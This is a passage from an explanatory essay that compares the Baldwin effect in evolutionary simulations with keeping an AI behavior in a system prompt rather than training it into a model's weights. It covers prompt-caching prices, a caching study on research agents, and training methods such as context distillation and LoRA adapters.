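The simulation does not show how high the cost of learning has to be to drive assimilation. Mayley chose parents by rank, so an individual that scored 20 had the same advantage over one that scored 19.5 as it would have had over one that scored 19.99. With a cost of 0.01, the genotypes would have ranked in the same order and the effect would have been the same. In Hinton and Nowlan's model, where reproduction is proportional to fitness, drift can overwhelm such a small difference.

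Ranking also makes the comparison of speeds less informative. Costly learning added half a point to the score of every imperfect genotype, which raised average scores but left the genotypes in the same order, so genetic evolution didn't speed up. Free learning changed the order only by tying genotypes one bit short with perfect ones. With free learning, the population reached the top score sooner because a genotype needed only 19 correct bits to get it.

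### Stalling, and what restarts evolution

Red'ko measured how far from the best genotype a population stops. Each of the 100 simulated organisms had a genotype of 100 symbols, about 50 of which were wrong at the start. Fitness fell by 63% for each symbol still wrong after learning. Learning itself carried no fitness penalty and corrected three quarters of the errors on average.

Genotypes improved at first but stalled with about 6.2 symbols still wrong. Since learning usually corrected an error, one more wrong symbol in the genotype reduced average fitness by only about 16%, while mutation kept introducing new errors. When learning was half as intense, genotypes improved more slowly but ended up with only about 1.4 symbols wrong.

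Populations that never learned made no progress. With 50 errors, an organism's fitness was so close to zero that a small random contribution from the environment hid any difference between genotypes. But when Red'ko let a population learn for 1,000 generations and then switched learning off, it quickly reached the best genotype. Learning had brought the population close enough to that genotype for selection to work, but had also kept it from getting closer.

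Penalizing learning also removed the hiding effect. When organisms lost fitness for each symbol they changed, populations found the best genotype within 200 generations. However, the penalty was extreme, since correcting a symbol reduced fitness as much as leaving it wrong. The result shows that a large enough penalty can restore selection, but provides little evidence about a modest one.

In *The rise and fall of learning*, Watson and Wiles (2002) simulated the evolution of small neural networks that had to tell food from toxin. Each network inherited its starting connections and a learning rate, which set how much it adjusted after each example. A high rate helped a poor network improve quickly, but it could also make a good one overshoot and get worse. The cost of learning came from this side effect, not from a penalty subtracted from fitness.

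The average learning rate rose for about 100 generations, until nearly every network could learn the task. It then fell sharply while performance stayed high, because the networks were born with more of the behavior. The rate never reached zero, and Watson and Wiles suggest that selection weakened as the remaining disadvantage of learning shrank. They had adjusted the task beforehand so that only one or two of the first networks could barely learn it. The simulation therefore shows that assimilation can proceed this far, but it can't be used to estimate how often it does.

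Watson and Wiles report that in an earlier simulation by French and Messinger with no learning cost, genetic improvement stagnated once individuals could learn the correct behavior. In *Mutual influence of learning and evolution*, Dopazo and Perazzo (2002) extended Hinton and Nowlan's model to simple neural networks in which learning could adjust some of the connections, and found that efficient learning halted the Baldwin effect.

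### Learned behaviors with no genetic path

When the cost of learning is high, selection favors making a learned behavior innate, but small genetic changes have to bring animals steadily closer to that behavior. Mayley calls this condition neighborhood correlation. It holds when individuals with similar phenotypes also have similar genotypes.

Mayley built a version of the simulation in which this was not the case. If a genotype had an even number of 1s, the phenotype was a copy of it. If the number was odd, every bit was reversed. A four-bit example shows the difficulty. Genotype 1000 has one 1, so its phenotype is 0111. An individual with this phenotype can learn the ideal behavior, 1111, by changing one bit. To be born with the ideal behavior, it would need the genotype 1111, which is three mutations away:

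| Genotype | Phenotype at birth | Number of 1s in the phenotype |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 0111 | 3 |
| 1100 | 1100 | 2 |
| 1110 | 0001 | 1 |
| 1111 | 1111 | 4 |

The first two mutations each make the individual worse, so selection removes it before it can reach the end of the path. Changing the bits in a different order does not help. In the 20-bit simulation, individuals kept learning and incurring the half-point penalty for it, but the learned improvements did not become innate. Evolution without learning also failed to find the optimum there, so the barrier was the lack of a viable path, not learning itself. Mayley adds that most evolutionary simulations allow larger genetic jumps than this one, which makes the problem less severe.

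Hinton and Nowlan explained that directly inheriting a learned behavior would require working backward from the behavior to the genes that produce it, which is generally very hard. Context distillation does something close to this with a language model's weights, so a developer doesn't need a path of small changes that are all useful on their own. If a prompted behavior stays out of the weights, the lack of such a path is therefore a less likely reason than it would be for a learned behavior that stays out of the genes.

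### Genes for learning and genes for behaving

Federici argues in *Culture and the Baldwin Effect* that even a high cost of learning may not be enough to cause genetic assimilation. Selection can reduce that cost by favoring either animals born with more of the behavior or animals that are better at learning it. If a population becomes specialized for learning, it may move away from genotypes that could produce the behavior without learning.

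Federici simulated agents that collected resources on a grid. Each agent inherited a neural network and could hold up to 20 learned rules about which action had worked in which situation. It could learn rules from its own experience or copy them from an agent next to it. Newborn agents started close to a parent. The number of a neighbor's rules that an agent could copy in one time step varied between runs, from none to all 20.

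As copying got faster, the number of populations that built the behavior into their genes fell until copying reached intermediate speeds, then rose again. Learning cost alone doesn't explain the rise. Faster copying lowers that cost by giving a newborn useful behavior earlier in life, which would have made populations steadily less likely to build the behavior into their genes.

Federici attributes this to the genes that copying required. When copying took some time, a newborn did best if it stayed near others and collected rules before looking for resources. Genes for waiting and copying were very different from genes for foraging immediately, so a population that had evolved one approach seldom switched to the other. At the highest copying speed, a newborn received all its parent's rules at once, whatever its genes. It no longer had to be specialized for copying, so the population could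 move toward innate behavior more easily.

The evidence for this explanation is limited. Federici ran only 20 populations at each speed, and changing the speed altered the learning cost, the quality of the shared rules and the genes needed to acquire them, all at once. The simulation shows that assimilation does not always decline as the cost of learning falls, but it does not establish that a population would keep learning a behavior, rather than assimilate it, no matter how high that cost became.

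### Cultural inheritance as a shield

Learning from others can also weaken selection by making a behavior more reliable. In *What the Baldwin Effect affects depends on the nature of plasticity* (2020), Morgan, Suchow and Griffiths simulated 1,000 organisms that could each acquire ten useful traits. For each trait, an organism had either a fixed gene, which guaranteed the trait, or a plastic gene, which produced it with probability p. Plasticity took no time or energy, but it could fail.

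The fixed gene's advantage was therefore that it always produced the trait. If a trait adds one point of fitness and plasticity produces it 60% of the time, an organism with the plastic gene averages 0.4 points less than one with the fixed gene. This loss is also a learning cost, because an organism born with the trait would avoid it. Fixed genes became more common for traits that were hard to acquire, contributed more to fitness or supported other traits.

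The researchers then let organisms learn from the previous generation. The chance of acquiring a trait rose with the share of that generation, ρ, that had it:

p = p_min + (p_max − p_min) × ρ

p_min is the chance of learning the trait when nobody in the previous generation has it, and p_max is the chance when everybody does. About 90% of genes ended up fixed when p_max was 0, but only about 10% did when it was 1, which is what mutation alone would produce. p_max had roughly six times as much influence as p_min. As a trait spread, the difficulty of discovering it alone mattered less, because nearly everyone could learn it from others.

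Culture could even reverse assimilation. In some runs, organisms learned a trait poorly from others until it was common, and then learned it easily. Fixed genes for the trait spread first because learning was unreliable. Once these genes had made the trait common enough to learn easily, selection for them weakened and mutation reduced their number again.

Morgan and colleagues also tested the effect of difficulty, using 2,400 human participants in place of simulated organisms over 40 generations. Participants had 15 seconds to study which of eight cartoon amoebas were "good" and then classified them from memory. Each person received simulated genes, and a fixed gene made the answer for one amoeba count as correct whatever the person chose. With the easiest rule, people classified 99% of amoebas correctly, and fixed genes became no more common than mutation alone would make them. With the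 hardest rule, accuracy was 85% and fixed genes spread the most. The experiment supports the prediction that easy learning weakens selection, but it did not include cultural inheritance.

### Why a prompt is closer to culture than to trial and error

Each of Hinton and Nowlan's learners starts from nothing and can't pass on what it discovers. Writing the furniture shop's system prompt probably took trial and error too, but the shop only has to do it once. Its software can then copy the full instructions into every request, much as a newborn in Federici's fastest condition received all its parent's rules at once.

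Learning effort grows more slowly with a behavior's complexity when the learner can copy the behavior instead of discovering it. With ten independent yes-or-no settings, a learner that guesses at random needs 1,024 trials on average, and an eleventh setting doubles that number. Written instructions can state ten settings in ten lines, and an eleventh adds one line. A short prompt may therefore be enough to produce a behavior that would take each learner far too many trials to discover.

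In some ways, a stored prompt shields a model's weights from training pressure more than culture shielded genes from selection in these simulations. Organisms in the model by Morgan and colleagues learned a trait most reliably when it was already widespread, whereas a prompt can work from the first request and needs only one surviving copy. A prompt can also outlast the model it was written for. If the shop moves to a new model that follows the prompt equally well, it can send the same 4,000 tokens and keep the behavior without having trained it into either model's weights.

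In the model by Morgan and colleagues, learning costs nothing when it succeeds, so reliable culture leaves a fixed gene with no advantage. Prompting differs because the shop pays for the prompt's tokens each time it uses the prompt, even if the model follows it perfectly. In Mayley's equation, C becomes smaller but does not reach zero, so some pressure to train the behavior in remains. The strength of that pressure depends partly on the price of tokens.

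Harvey's threshold cannot be used to determine when the pressure to train a behavior into the weights becomes too weak to matter. The threshold depends on population size because chance affects which animals reproduce, but a developer does not choose what to train at random. A large developer could calculate that training would save 0.02% of its costs and decide that this was worth having, although it would have to pay for the training before it saved anything.

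## What it costs to keep a behavior in a prompt

Prompt caching makes repeated instructions cheaper by skipping one part of the computation. The larger that part's share of a prompt's cost, the more caching weakens the case for training behaviors into the weights.

### What happens in one request

A language model handles a request in two phases. During prefill, it processes the whole input, which for the furniture shop might be 4,000 tokens of instructions and a 100-token question from a customer. During decoding, it produces the answer one token at a time.

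Both phases rely on attention, the operation that lets earlier tokens influence the current one. In each layer, the model computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the key of each token so far, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to average the values:

output for token t = Σ wⱼ vⱼ, where wⱼ is proportional to exp(qₜ · kⱼ / √d)

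Here q, k and v are the query, key and value, and d is the length of a key. When the model writes about a refund, the tokens that set the shop's returns period may get large weights.

A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they stay the same as the answer grows. The model therefore computes the prompt's keys and values once during prefill, stores them, and reuses them for every token it writes.

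The stored keys and values are normally useful only until the answer is finished. OpenAI explains to its customers that with prompt caching, the provider keeps them for later requests. If the next request starts with the same 4,000 tokens, the model only has to process the new question.

The match has to be exact from the first token, because changing one token changes the keys and values of all the tokens after it. If the shop's software put the current time at the top of the instructions, the provider could reuse nothing below it, but it could reuse nearly everything if the time came at the end. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, loads a skill (a reusable package of instructions for one kind of task) by adding its instructions as a later message. Anthropic notes that this keeps the cached opening intact.

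Caching doesn't reduce the computation needed for decoding. Each token of a 200-token answer still attends to all 4,000 tokens of instructions, which brings the average to about 4,200 tokens, compared with about 200 if the shop had trained the instructions into the weights. Attention is a small part of the computation at this length, but its share grows as prompts get longer.

The stored numbers also take up memory. In a hypothetical model with 80 layers, where each token's key and value contain 1,024 numbers each per layer at two bytes a number, one token needs about 330 kilobytes and the shop's 4,000 tokens of instructions need 1.3 gigabytes. Some providers charge for this storage directly. Google listed a fee of $4.50 per million tokens per hour for caches that customers set up explicitly on Gemini 3 Pro Preview, or about 43 cents a day for the shop's instructions.

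### What providers charge

Providers usually charge three rates for input: the ordinary rate for uncached input, a cache write rate for tokens they process and store, and a cache read rate for tokens already stored. The table gives prices per million tokens from Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Google Cloud, as of the start of December 2026. The last two columns apply these prices to the 40 million instruction tokens the shop sends each day.

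| Model | Uncached input | Cache write, by lifetime | Cache read | Shop's daily cost, uncached | Shop's daily cost, all cache reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $10.00 (5 min), $16.00 (1 hour) | $0.20 | $320 | $8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $5.00 (5 min), $8.00 (1 hour) | $0.20 | $160 | $8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 | $2.50 (5 min), $4.00 (1 hour) | $0.10 | $80 | $4 |
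| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.125 (5 min), $0.20 (1 hour) | $0.01 | $4 | $0.40 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $10.00 (30 min), $20.00 (12 hours) | $0.40 | $320 | $16 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $2.50 (30 min), $5.00 (12 hours) | $0.10 | $80 | $4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $4.00 | None listed | $0.20 | $160 | $8 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $3.00 | $3.75 from January 12, 2027 | $0.15 | $120 | $6 |

(The Haiku prices are for requests of up to 100,000 tokens.)

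A cache read costs between 2.5% and 10% of the uncached price, depending on the model. Cache writes add little for a busy shop. Storing the instructions once on Claude Fable 5.2 costs 4 cents, and at 10,000 requests a day, one arrives every nine seconds on average, so the cache rarely expires. When the shop rewrites its returns policy, storing the new version costs about 4 cents again.

In a single request to Fable 5.2, a 100-token question costs 0.08 cents and a 200-token answer costs 0.8 cents. The instructions add 3.2 cents without caching, or 78% of the total, and 0.08 cents with a cache read, or about 8%. If the shop trained the instructions into the weights and the price per token stayed the same, it would save at most that 8%, before paying for the training.

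A shop with few requests may not get these savings. If it had 100 requests a day, evenly spaced, they would arrive more than 14 minutes apart. A five-minute cache would expire before each new request, so the shop would pay the write price every time and spend $4.00 a day, compared with $3.20 without caching. With a one-hour cache, it would pay for one write and 99 reads, about 14 cents in total, because each use renews the cache at no extra charge.

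With its longer caching option, OpenAI guarantees the cheaper read price for 12 hours after a write, but reading the cache does not restart that period. The cached keys and values are stored on individual machines, and above about 15 requests a minute, some requests may go to a machine that doesn't have them. A busy operator might therefore have to pay for several writes of the same prompt.

### When a shorter prompt costs more

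Providers cache only prompts above a minimum length. The minimum is 1,024 tokens for OpenAI's models from GPT-5.6 onward. Google sets it at 4,096 for recent Gemini 3 models, so the shop's 4,000 tokens of instructions would fall just short. The early November edition of Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists a minimum of 512 tokens for most of the company's newer models and up to 4,096 for some older ones.

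These minimums can make a short prompt more expensive than a long one. OpenAI gives a formula for when it pays to lengthen a prompt so that it qualifies for caching. Let M be the minimum length, L the length of the short prompt, N the number of requests, and w and r the write and read prices as fractions of the uncached price. Sending the short prompt uncached costs N × L. Lengthening it to M tokens, storing it once and reading it every other time costs M × (w + (N − 1) × r). The two are equal when:

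L = M × (r + (w − r) / N)

On GPT-6.2 Sol, w is 1.25 and r is 0.05, so at 10,000 requests the formula gives a break-even length of about 51 tokens. A 60-token prompt would therefore cost more than a 1,024-token prompt that stayed in the cache all day.

This affects how much money training can save. At those prices, the shop's 4,000 cached tokens cost about the same as 200 uncached ones. Suppose it trained most of the instructions into the model but still needed a 300-token prompt for the rest. Its spending on instructions would rise by about half, unless it added 724 tokens of harmless filler to reach the minimum length for caching. To save much money, it would have to shorten the prompt much further or remove it.

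Minimum lengths therefore create a gap between a long prompt and no prompt, much like the one that blocked the genetic path in Mayley's simulation. This gap removes some of the reward for training in the instructions gradually, though a developer can still train them all in at once.

### How prices have changed

Caching became widely available in 2024. The programmer Willison (2025) recorded the offers on a blog. In May 2024, Google announced a version that discounted repeated input but charged by the hour for storage. By August, DeepSeek was automatically applying discounts of up to 90%, and Anthropic had introduced cache reads at 10% of the normal price. By October, OpenAI had introduced a 50% discount. In May 2025, Google added automatic caching with a 75% discount and no storage fee.

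In August 2024, Anthropic's Alex Albert promoted caching as a way to put many examples in a prompt and get "an alternative to a model finetuned on your task", as quoted by Willison. The hiding hypothesis depends on cached prompts being a substitute for training, and at least one provider was marketing them as one. The marketing doesn't show that any customer gave up fine-tuning.

Cache reads have since become cheaper relative to ordinary input. In October 2025, Anthropic still charged 10% of the input price for them. It now charges 5% on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and 2.5% on Fable 5.2.

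Whether prompting has become cheaper depends on which models one compares. The price of a given quality of answer can fall while the newest models become more expensive. One way to estimate the change in price for a given quality is to compare models within the same product line. The older prices below come from Anthropic's *Pricing* and from OpenAI.

| Earlier and later model | Uncached input | Change | Cache read | Change |
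|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 to 5.5 | $15 to $4 | −73% | $1.50 to $0.20 | −87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 5.5 | $3 to $2 | −33% | $0.30 to $0.10 | −67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.5 | $1 to $0.10 | −90% | $0.10 to $0.01 | −90% |
| Claude Fable 5 to 5.2 | $10 to $8 | −20% | $1.00 to $0.20 | −80% |
| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | $10 to $8 | −20% | $1.00 to $0.40 | −60% |
| GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 to $2 | 0% | $0.20 to $0.10 | −50% |

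If the later model handles the shop's complaints at least as well as the earlier one, the price of a fixed level of performance has fallen by at least this much. It may have fallen further, since a later model from a cheaper line might also be good enough. These figures cover only prices, so the shop would have to test the models on its own complaints to compare their performance.

Prices have changed differently this year for buyers who always use the most advanced model. At the start of 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $5 per million uncached tokens and $0.50 per million cached tokens. Fable 5.2 costs $8 and $0.20, so the uncached price rose 60% and the cached price fell 60%. OpenAI raised both prices, from $1.75 and $0.175 for GPT-5.2 in January to $8 and $0.40 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Google doubled its uncached price from $2 to $4 between Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Gemini 4 Argon, but kept cache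 reads at $0.20.

In all three cases, cached input has become cheaper relative to uncached input. This gives customers who use the best models more reason to keep instructions the same from one request to the next and less reason to remove them.

Some of the low prices have been temporary. Until November 30, Google Cloud gave customers back half their spending on Gemini 4 Argon as credits, so the effective price doubled on December 1. An operator deciding whether to train has to guess what prompting will cost over the life of the trained model, and current prices are only a rough guide.

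Total spending on instructions can rise even while every price falls, because software may send more tokens, for example when operators replace single answers with AI agents. An agent makes a series of requests as it works through a task, and most of them repeat the system prompt. An agent that sends a 10,000-token prompt 50 times uses half a million tokens of instructions on a single task. On Fable 5.2 this costs $4 without caching and about 20 cents with it. Even the cached version costs more than twice the 8 cents needed to send the prompt once uncached.

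For the hiding hypothesis, total spending on a behavior matters more than the price per token. A 95% discount removes most of the financial reason to train the behavior into the weights if the number of requests stays the same, but a twentyfold increase in requests restores that reason in full.

### Caching tested on research agents

List prices show the most that caching can save, and actual software may save less. *Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) measured the savings for agents that searched the web to answer research questions from DeepResearch Bench, a benchmark written by experts in 22 fields. Each agent had a 10,000-token system prompt with instructions on using tools, breaking down questions and writing reports.

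The researchers tested four models under four conditions, with 40 questions for each combination. In three conditions, they inserted unique strings of characters to limit what the provider could reuse from earlier requests. In the first, a string at the very beginning of the prompt prevented any reuse, which gave a baseline without caching. In the second, a string at the end of the system prompt limited reuse to the system prompt. In the third, they also added a string after each search result to keep the results out of the cache. In the fourth, they added no strings, so the provider could cache everything.

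The table shows how each form of caching changed the total cost and the time until the first part of the answer arrived.

| Model | Cost, across the three forms of caching | Delay, system prompt only | Delay, search results excluded | Delay, everything cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −79% to −81% | −10.5% | −13.0% | −9.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −78% to −79% | −22.9% | −20.9% | −21.8% |
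| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −28% to −41% | −6.1% | +2.9% | −6.0% |
| GPT-4o | −46% to −48% | −30.9% | −28.1% | +8.8% |

Every form of caching reduced the cost for every model. Caching the conversation as well as the system prompt made little difference for most models, because the system prompt accounted for most of the repeated tokens. Caching saved less on GPT-4o than on GPT-5.2, mainly because GPT-4o's cache reads cost half the normal input price, compared with a tenth for the other models. It also saved far less on Gemini 2.5 Pro than on GPT-5.2, although both had the same 90% discount. Google does not guarantee that automatic caching will find a match, so some Gemini requests may have missed the cache.

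Caching's effect on delay was less predictable. Caching everything made GPT-4o 8.8% slower to start answering, and excluding search results from the cache made Gemini 2.5 Pro 2.9% slower. Lumer and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o lost time storing search results that no later session would use.

They also varied the length of the system prompt from 500 to 50,000 tokens. With prompts of 500 to 2,000 tokens, caching typically saved between 10% and 45%. At 50,000 tokens, it cut the median cost of a session from $0.253 to $0.029 on GPT-5.2 (89%), from $0.667 to $0.080 on Claude Sonnet 4.5 (88%), and from $0.414 to $0.192 on GPT-4o (54%). The savings grow because a longer prompt accounts for more of the total cost. Varying the number of searches and other tool calls between 3 and 50 had little effect on the percentage saved.

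Caching alone can't explain the figure for GPT-4o. Its cache reads cost half as much as ordinary input, and output gets no discount, so caching can save at most 50%. The cached sessions must also have used fewer tokens, perhaps because the agents happened to take fewer steps or write less. The results at 500 tokens suggest similar variation. A prompt that short is below the providers' minimum for caching, yet three of the models took 10–18% longer to respond in the supposedly cached conditions. The researchers attribute this to differences in server load. Such variation is too small to explain the large savings at 50,000 tokens, but differences of a few percentage points, especially in delay, may not mean much.

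The study's prices are from January 2026. Cache reads on several leading models now cost 5% or less of the input price, so the same experiment would probably show larger savings on long prompts.

### Delay and space in the context

Caching can shorten only the wait before an answer begins, and it helps more with longer prompts. *Prompt caching with Claude*, which Anthropic published when it launched the feature in 2024, reports that caching cut the wait from 11.5 seconds to 2.4 with a 100,000-token book in the prompt, and from 1.6 seconds to 1.1 with a 10,000-token set of examples. These are a seller's figures for old models, but Lumer and colleagues found a similar pattern on GPT-4o, where caching cut the wait for a 50,000-token prompt from 4.3 seconds to 1.7.

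If the saving is roughly proportional to length, caching the shop's 4,000 tokens would shorten each customer's wait by about a fifth of a second. Training the instructions into the weights would avoid the same processing, so the shop's answers would start little, if any, sooner than with caching. Caching may not shorten the wait on every request, though, because OpenAI promises the lower price for as long as a cache entry lasts but warns that it may not reuse the stored keys and values every time.

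A cached prompt also takes up as much space as an uncached one in the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle at once. This hardly matters for the shop, because its 4,000 tokens are about 0.4% of the 1,050,000 that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists for that model. It could matter more for an agent that has many tools and keeps a long record of its work.

Space can also cost money when a provider charges more for long requests. OpenAI doubles its input and cache prices on GPT-6 Astra once the input exceeds 272,000 tokens. On Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic charges five times as much for a request of more than 100,000 tokens, and cached tokens count toward the limit. A 98,000-token document sent to Haiku on its own costs just under 1 cent. If the operator adds 4,000 tokens of cached instructions, which would normally cost less than a hundredth of a cent, the request passes the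 limit and costs 4.9 cents. Most requests are far below these limits, and on most of its recent models Anthropic charges the same price per token at any length.

### Instructions that a model misses

A model may also fail to follow part of its prompt. Caching lowers the price of the prompt but has no direct effect on this failure, because the model uses the same keys and values whether the provider has just computed them or stored them earlier.

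Small failure rates add up when a prompt contains many instructions. Suppose the shop has 40 instructions that apply to every reply, and the model follows each one 99% of the time. If the failures are independent, it follows all 40 in only 67% of replies (0.99⁴⁰). If it follows each one 99.9% of the time, it follows all 40 in 96% of replies. Real failures are unlikely to be independent, since a difficult complaint may cause several at once. Many instructions also apply only to some requests. Still, the calculation shows why a model that seems reliable when someone tests each instruction separately can often break at least one in a reply.

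Instructions can also conflict. The shop might limit replies to 50 words but also require the full returns policy whenever a customer mentions a refund. If the policy is longer than 50 words, no reply can do both. Training on these instructions would not remove the conflict unless somebody first decided which instruction should take priority and chose training examples to match.

Lumer and colleagues measured money and delay but not the quality of the agents' answers, so the 89% saving they report at 50,000 tokens doesn't show whether an agent followed a prompt of that length as well as a shorter one. OpenAI recommends that customers who lengthen a prompt to qualify for caching check that the model's behavior stays the same. Extra text that saves money may still make the model's answers worse.

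Errors can cost more than cached tokens. Suppose the model misses an important instruction in one of every thousand requests, and each mistake takes $2 of an employee's time to fix. At 10,000 requests a day, the shop would spend $20 a day on mistakes and $8 on cached instructions for Fable 5.2. Without caching, the instructions would cost $320 a day, far more than the mistakes.

For a busy operator with a stable prompt, caching has cut the cost of repeating instructions by 90% or more. It has also reduced the delay, though this is noticeable mainly with long prompts. Caching does not reduce missed instructions or the space a prompt occupies, and both still count toward the learning cost in Mayley's equation. An operator with cheap cached tokens could therefore still have a good reason to train, but it would more likely be to reduce mistakes than to save tokens.

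## Methods for training a prompted behavior into weights

The most obvious way to train the furniture shop's instructions into a model, fine-tuning it on their text, makes the model more likely to write similar text. The shop instead wants a model that answers customers as though the instructions were in its prompt. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. With the list in its prompt, a model predicts that 64 comes next. After fine-tuning on the list, it doesn't predict that a new text will open with 64, although it quickly continues the sequence if someone starts counting.

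They introduced context distillation to solve this problem. It trains a model on its own prompted behavior instead of on the prompt.

### Context distillation step by step

The method uses two copies of the same model: a teacher, which receives the prompt, and a student, which does not. The shop could apply it like this:

1. Collect customers' questions, or have a model invent realistic ones.
2. Give the teacher each question together with the 4,000 tokens of instructions, and record its answer.
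3. Give the student the question alone, and compare the probabilities that the two copies assign to each token of the answer.
4. Adjust the student's weights so that its probabilities move closer to the teacher's. The teacher's weights stay fixed.

Training tries to minimize a quantity called the loss, which here measures how far the student is from the teacher:

L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

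C is the prompt, X is a piece of text, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the student with weights θ. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For a single token it is:

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) × ln( P(y) / Q(y) )

Suppose the next token in an answer is the length of the returns period. The teacher gives "30" a probability of 90% and "14" a probability of 10%, while the student, which has never received the policy, gives each 50%. The divergence is 0.37. If training raises the student's probability for "30" to 80%, the divergence falls to 0.04, and it reaches zero when the two copies give the same probabilities.

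Askell and colleagues used a prompt made of 14 conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. The distilled model did about as well as the prompted one on many of their tests, but not all. People who compared the two models' replies preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time, which suggests a small loss.

The original version drew its training texts from a large general corpus. Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, used questions from particular tasks and had the teacher write the answers, as in the steps above. On ten language tasks, the teacher's prompt contained a task description and four examples, and the teacher scored 43.4 on a measure of overlap with reference answers. The student received only the input, with nothing to indicate the task, and scored 9.0 before training and 34.7 afterward. Training closed about three quarters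 of the gap, and the student used one-eleventh as many tokens as the teacher.

A shop that changes its returns policy would have to replace instructions it had already trained into its model. This can be done, but the result depends on the training questions. Snell and colleagues trained a student to associate four tasks with four index numbers, then shuffled the numbers and trained it again. Given the correct new number, the student performed the task with 70% accuracy, compared with 81% for the prompted teacher. Given a wrong number, the student was not supposed to perform the task that the input came from, and it scored only 16% on that task. But this worked only when the researchers mixed inputs from all four tasks during training. When each instruction appeared only with its usual kind of input, accuracy with the wrong number was 61%, because the student could recognize the input and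 ignore the number.

### Training on the student's own answers

In ordinary context distillation, the student trains on the teacher's answers but later has to continue its own. One early mistake can take it into a situation that the training answers never covered. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, addressed this by having the student write the training answers. The student answers a question without the prompt. The teacher then receives the prompt, the question and the student's answer, and assigns probabilities to the possible tokens at each point in that answer. The loss is:

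L(θ) = E[ (1/|y|) × Σₜ D_KL( π_θ(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ π_teacher(· | c, x, y₍<t₎) ) ]

Here x is the question, c is the prompt, y is the student's answer, |y| is its length in tokens, and y₍<t₎ is the part of the answer before token t. E is the average over questions and answers.

The student now comes first in the divergence, which makes it a reverse KL divergence. The order matters when the student cannot match the teacher exactly. Suppose the shop's prompted model opens a reply with an apology 49.5% of the time, a question 49.5% of the time, and a promise of an immediate refund, which the policy forbids, 1% of the time. The table compares two imperfect students.

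| Student's probabilities (apology, question, forbidden promise) | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| 98%, 1%, 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Forward KL, which ordinary context distillation uses, favors the first student because that student covers everything the teacher might do, even though a third of its replies break the policy. Reverse KL favors the second student, which nearly always uses one good opening and rarely makes the forbidden promise.

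The Microsoft researchers tested both methods on two system prompts, one for answering medical exam questions and the other for identifying harmful posts. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Task and model | No prompt | Prompted | Ordinary distillation | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Medical, Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
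| Medical, Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Safety, Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Safety, Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Safety, Qwen2.5-7B | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

The on-policy method won in five of the six cases. Both kinds of student beat the prompted model every time, even though they were trained to copy it. The students again did better in related experiments on math and games, and Ye and colleagues suggest that practice on the training problems gave them an extra advantage there. In those experiments, the researchers saved the student every two steps and kept the version with the highest test accuracy, which makes trained students look somewhat better than they would in use.

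Training took only 50 steps with 128 answers each, or 6,400 in total. When the teacher shared the student's changing weights, training sometimes became unstable, and accuracy on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban was 18.8%, compared with 53.9% for a fixed teacher.

On-policy training also damaged other abilities less. A small Qwen model trained this way on the safety prompt scored about 4 percentage points higher on medical questions than a model trained on the same prompt with the ordinary method.

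### A separate adapter for each skill

A company may not want to change the whole model for every behavior. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional numbers, called an adapter. If a layer of the model uses a table of weights W with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, LoRA adds the product of two thin tables, B and A:

W′ = W + B × A

With 16 columns in B and 16 rows in A, the adapter for this layer contains 160,000 numbers instead of 25 million. Software can load it when needed and remove it afterward.

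In *Skill-to-LoRA*, Zhang and Qi (2026) trained one adapter for each of 21 software-engineering skills. They gave a model the skill's full instructions and had it generate requests that called for the skill and responses that followed it. They then trained the adapter on these requests and responses without the instructions. Each adapter was about 24 megabytes and had about 0.02% as many parameters as the 27-billion-parameter model it modified.

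With the adapters, the agent completed 65 of 210 test tasks. It completed 54 with the skills' full text in its prompt and 59 with no skill. If the outcomes were independent, a gap as large as 65 versus 54 would arise by chance about 23% of the time, so the test does not firmly establish that adapters work better than text. Some of the benefit also appeared with the wrong skill's adapter. In a smaller comparison, the agent passed 46.7% of tasks with the correct adapter and 35.6% with the adapter for the least similar skill. Even that adapter did as well as the correct skill's text.

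The token savings were modest. Compared with no skill, the full text increased tokens per step by an average of 13.4% across skills, and the adapters reduced them by 4.9%. When Zhang and Qi compared the adapters directly with the full text, they reported a saving of 6.6%. (This isn't the difference between the first two figures because those average each skill's percentage change.) An agent's context also includes files, commands and earlier steps, which an adapter doesn't remove. The saving in money could be even smaller, because most of the tokens in a skill repeated at every step would be billed at the lower cache-read price.

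People also can't read or edit adapters as they can a page of instructions, and training may not preserve unusual cases from the original text. The experiment used only one skill per task, whereas real agents often combine several.

### Trained prefixes and faster ways to write weights

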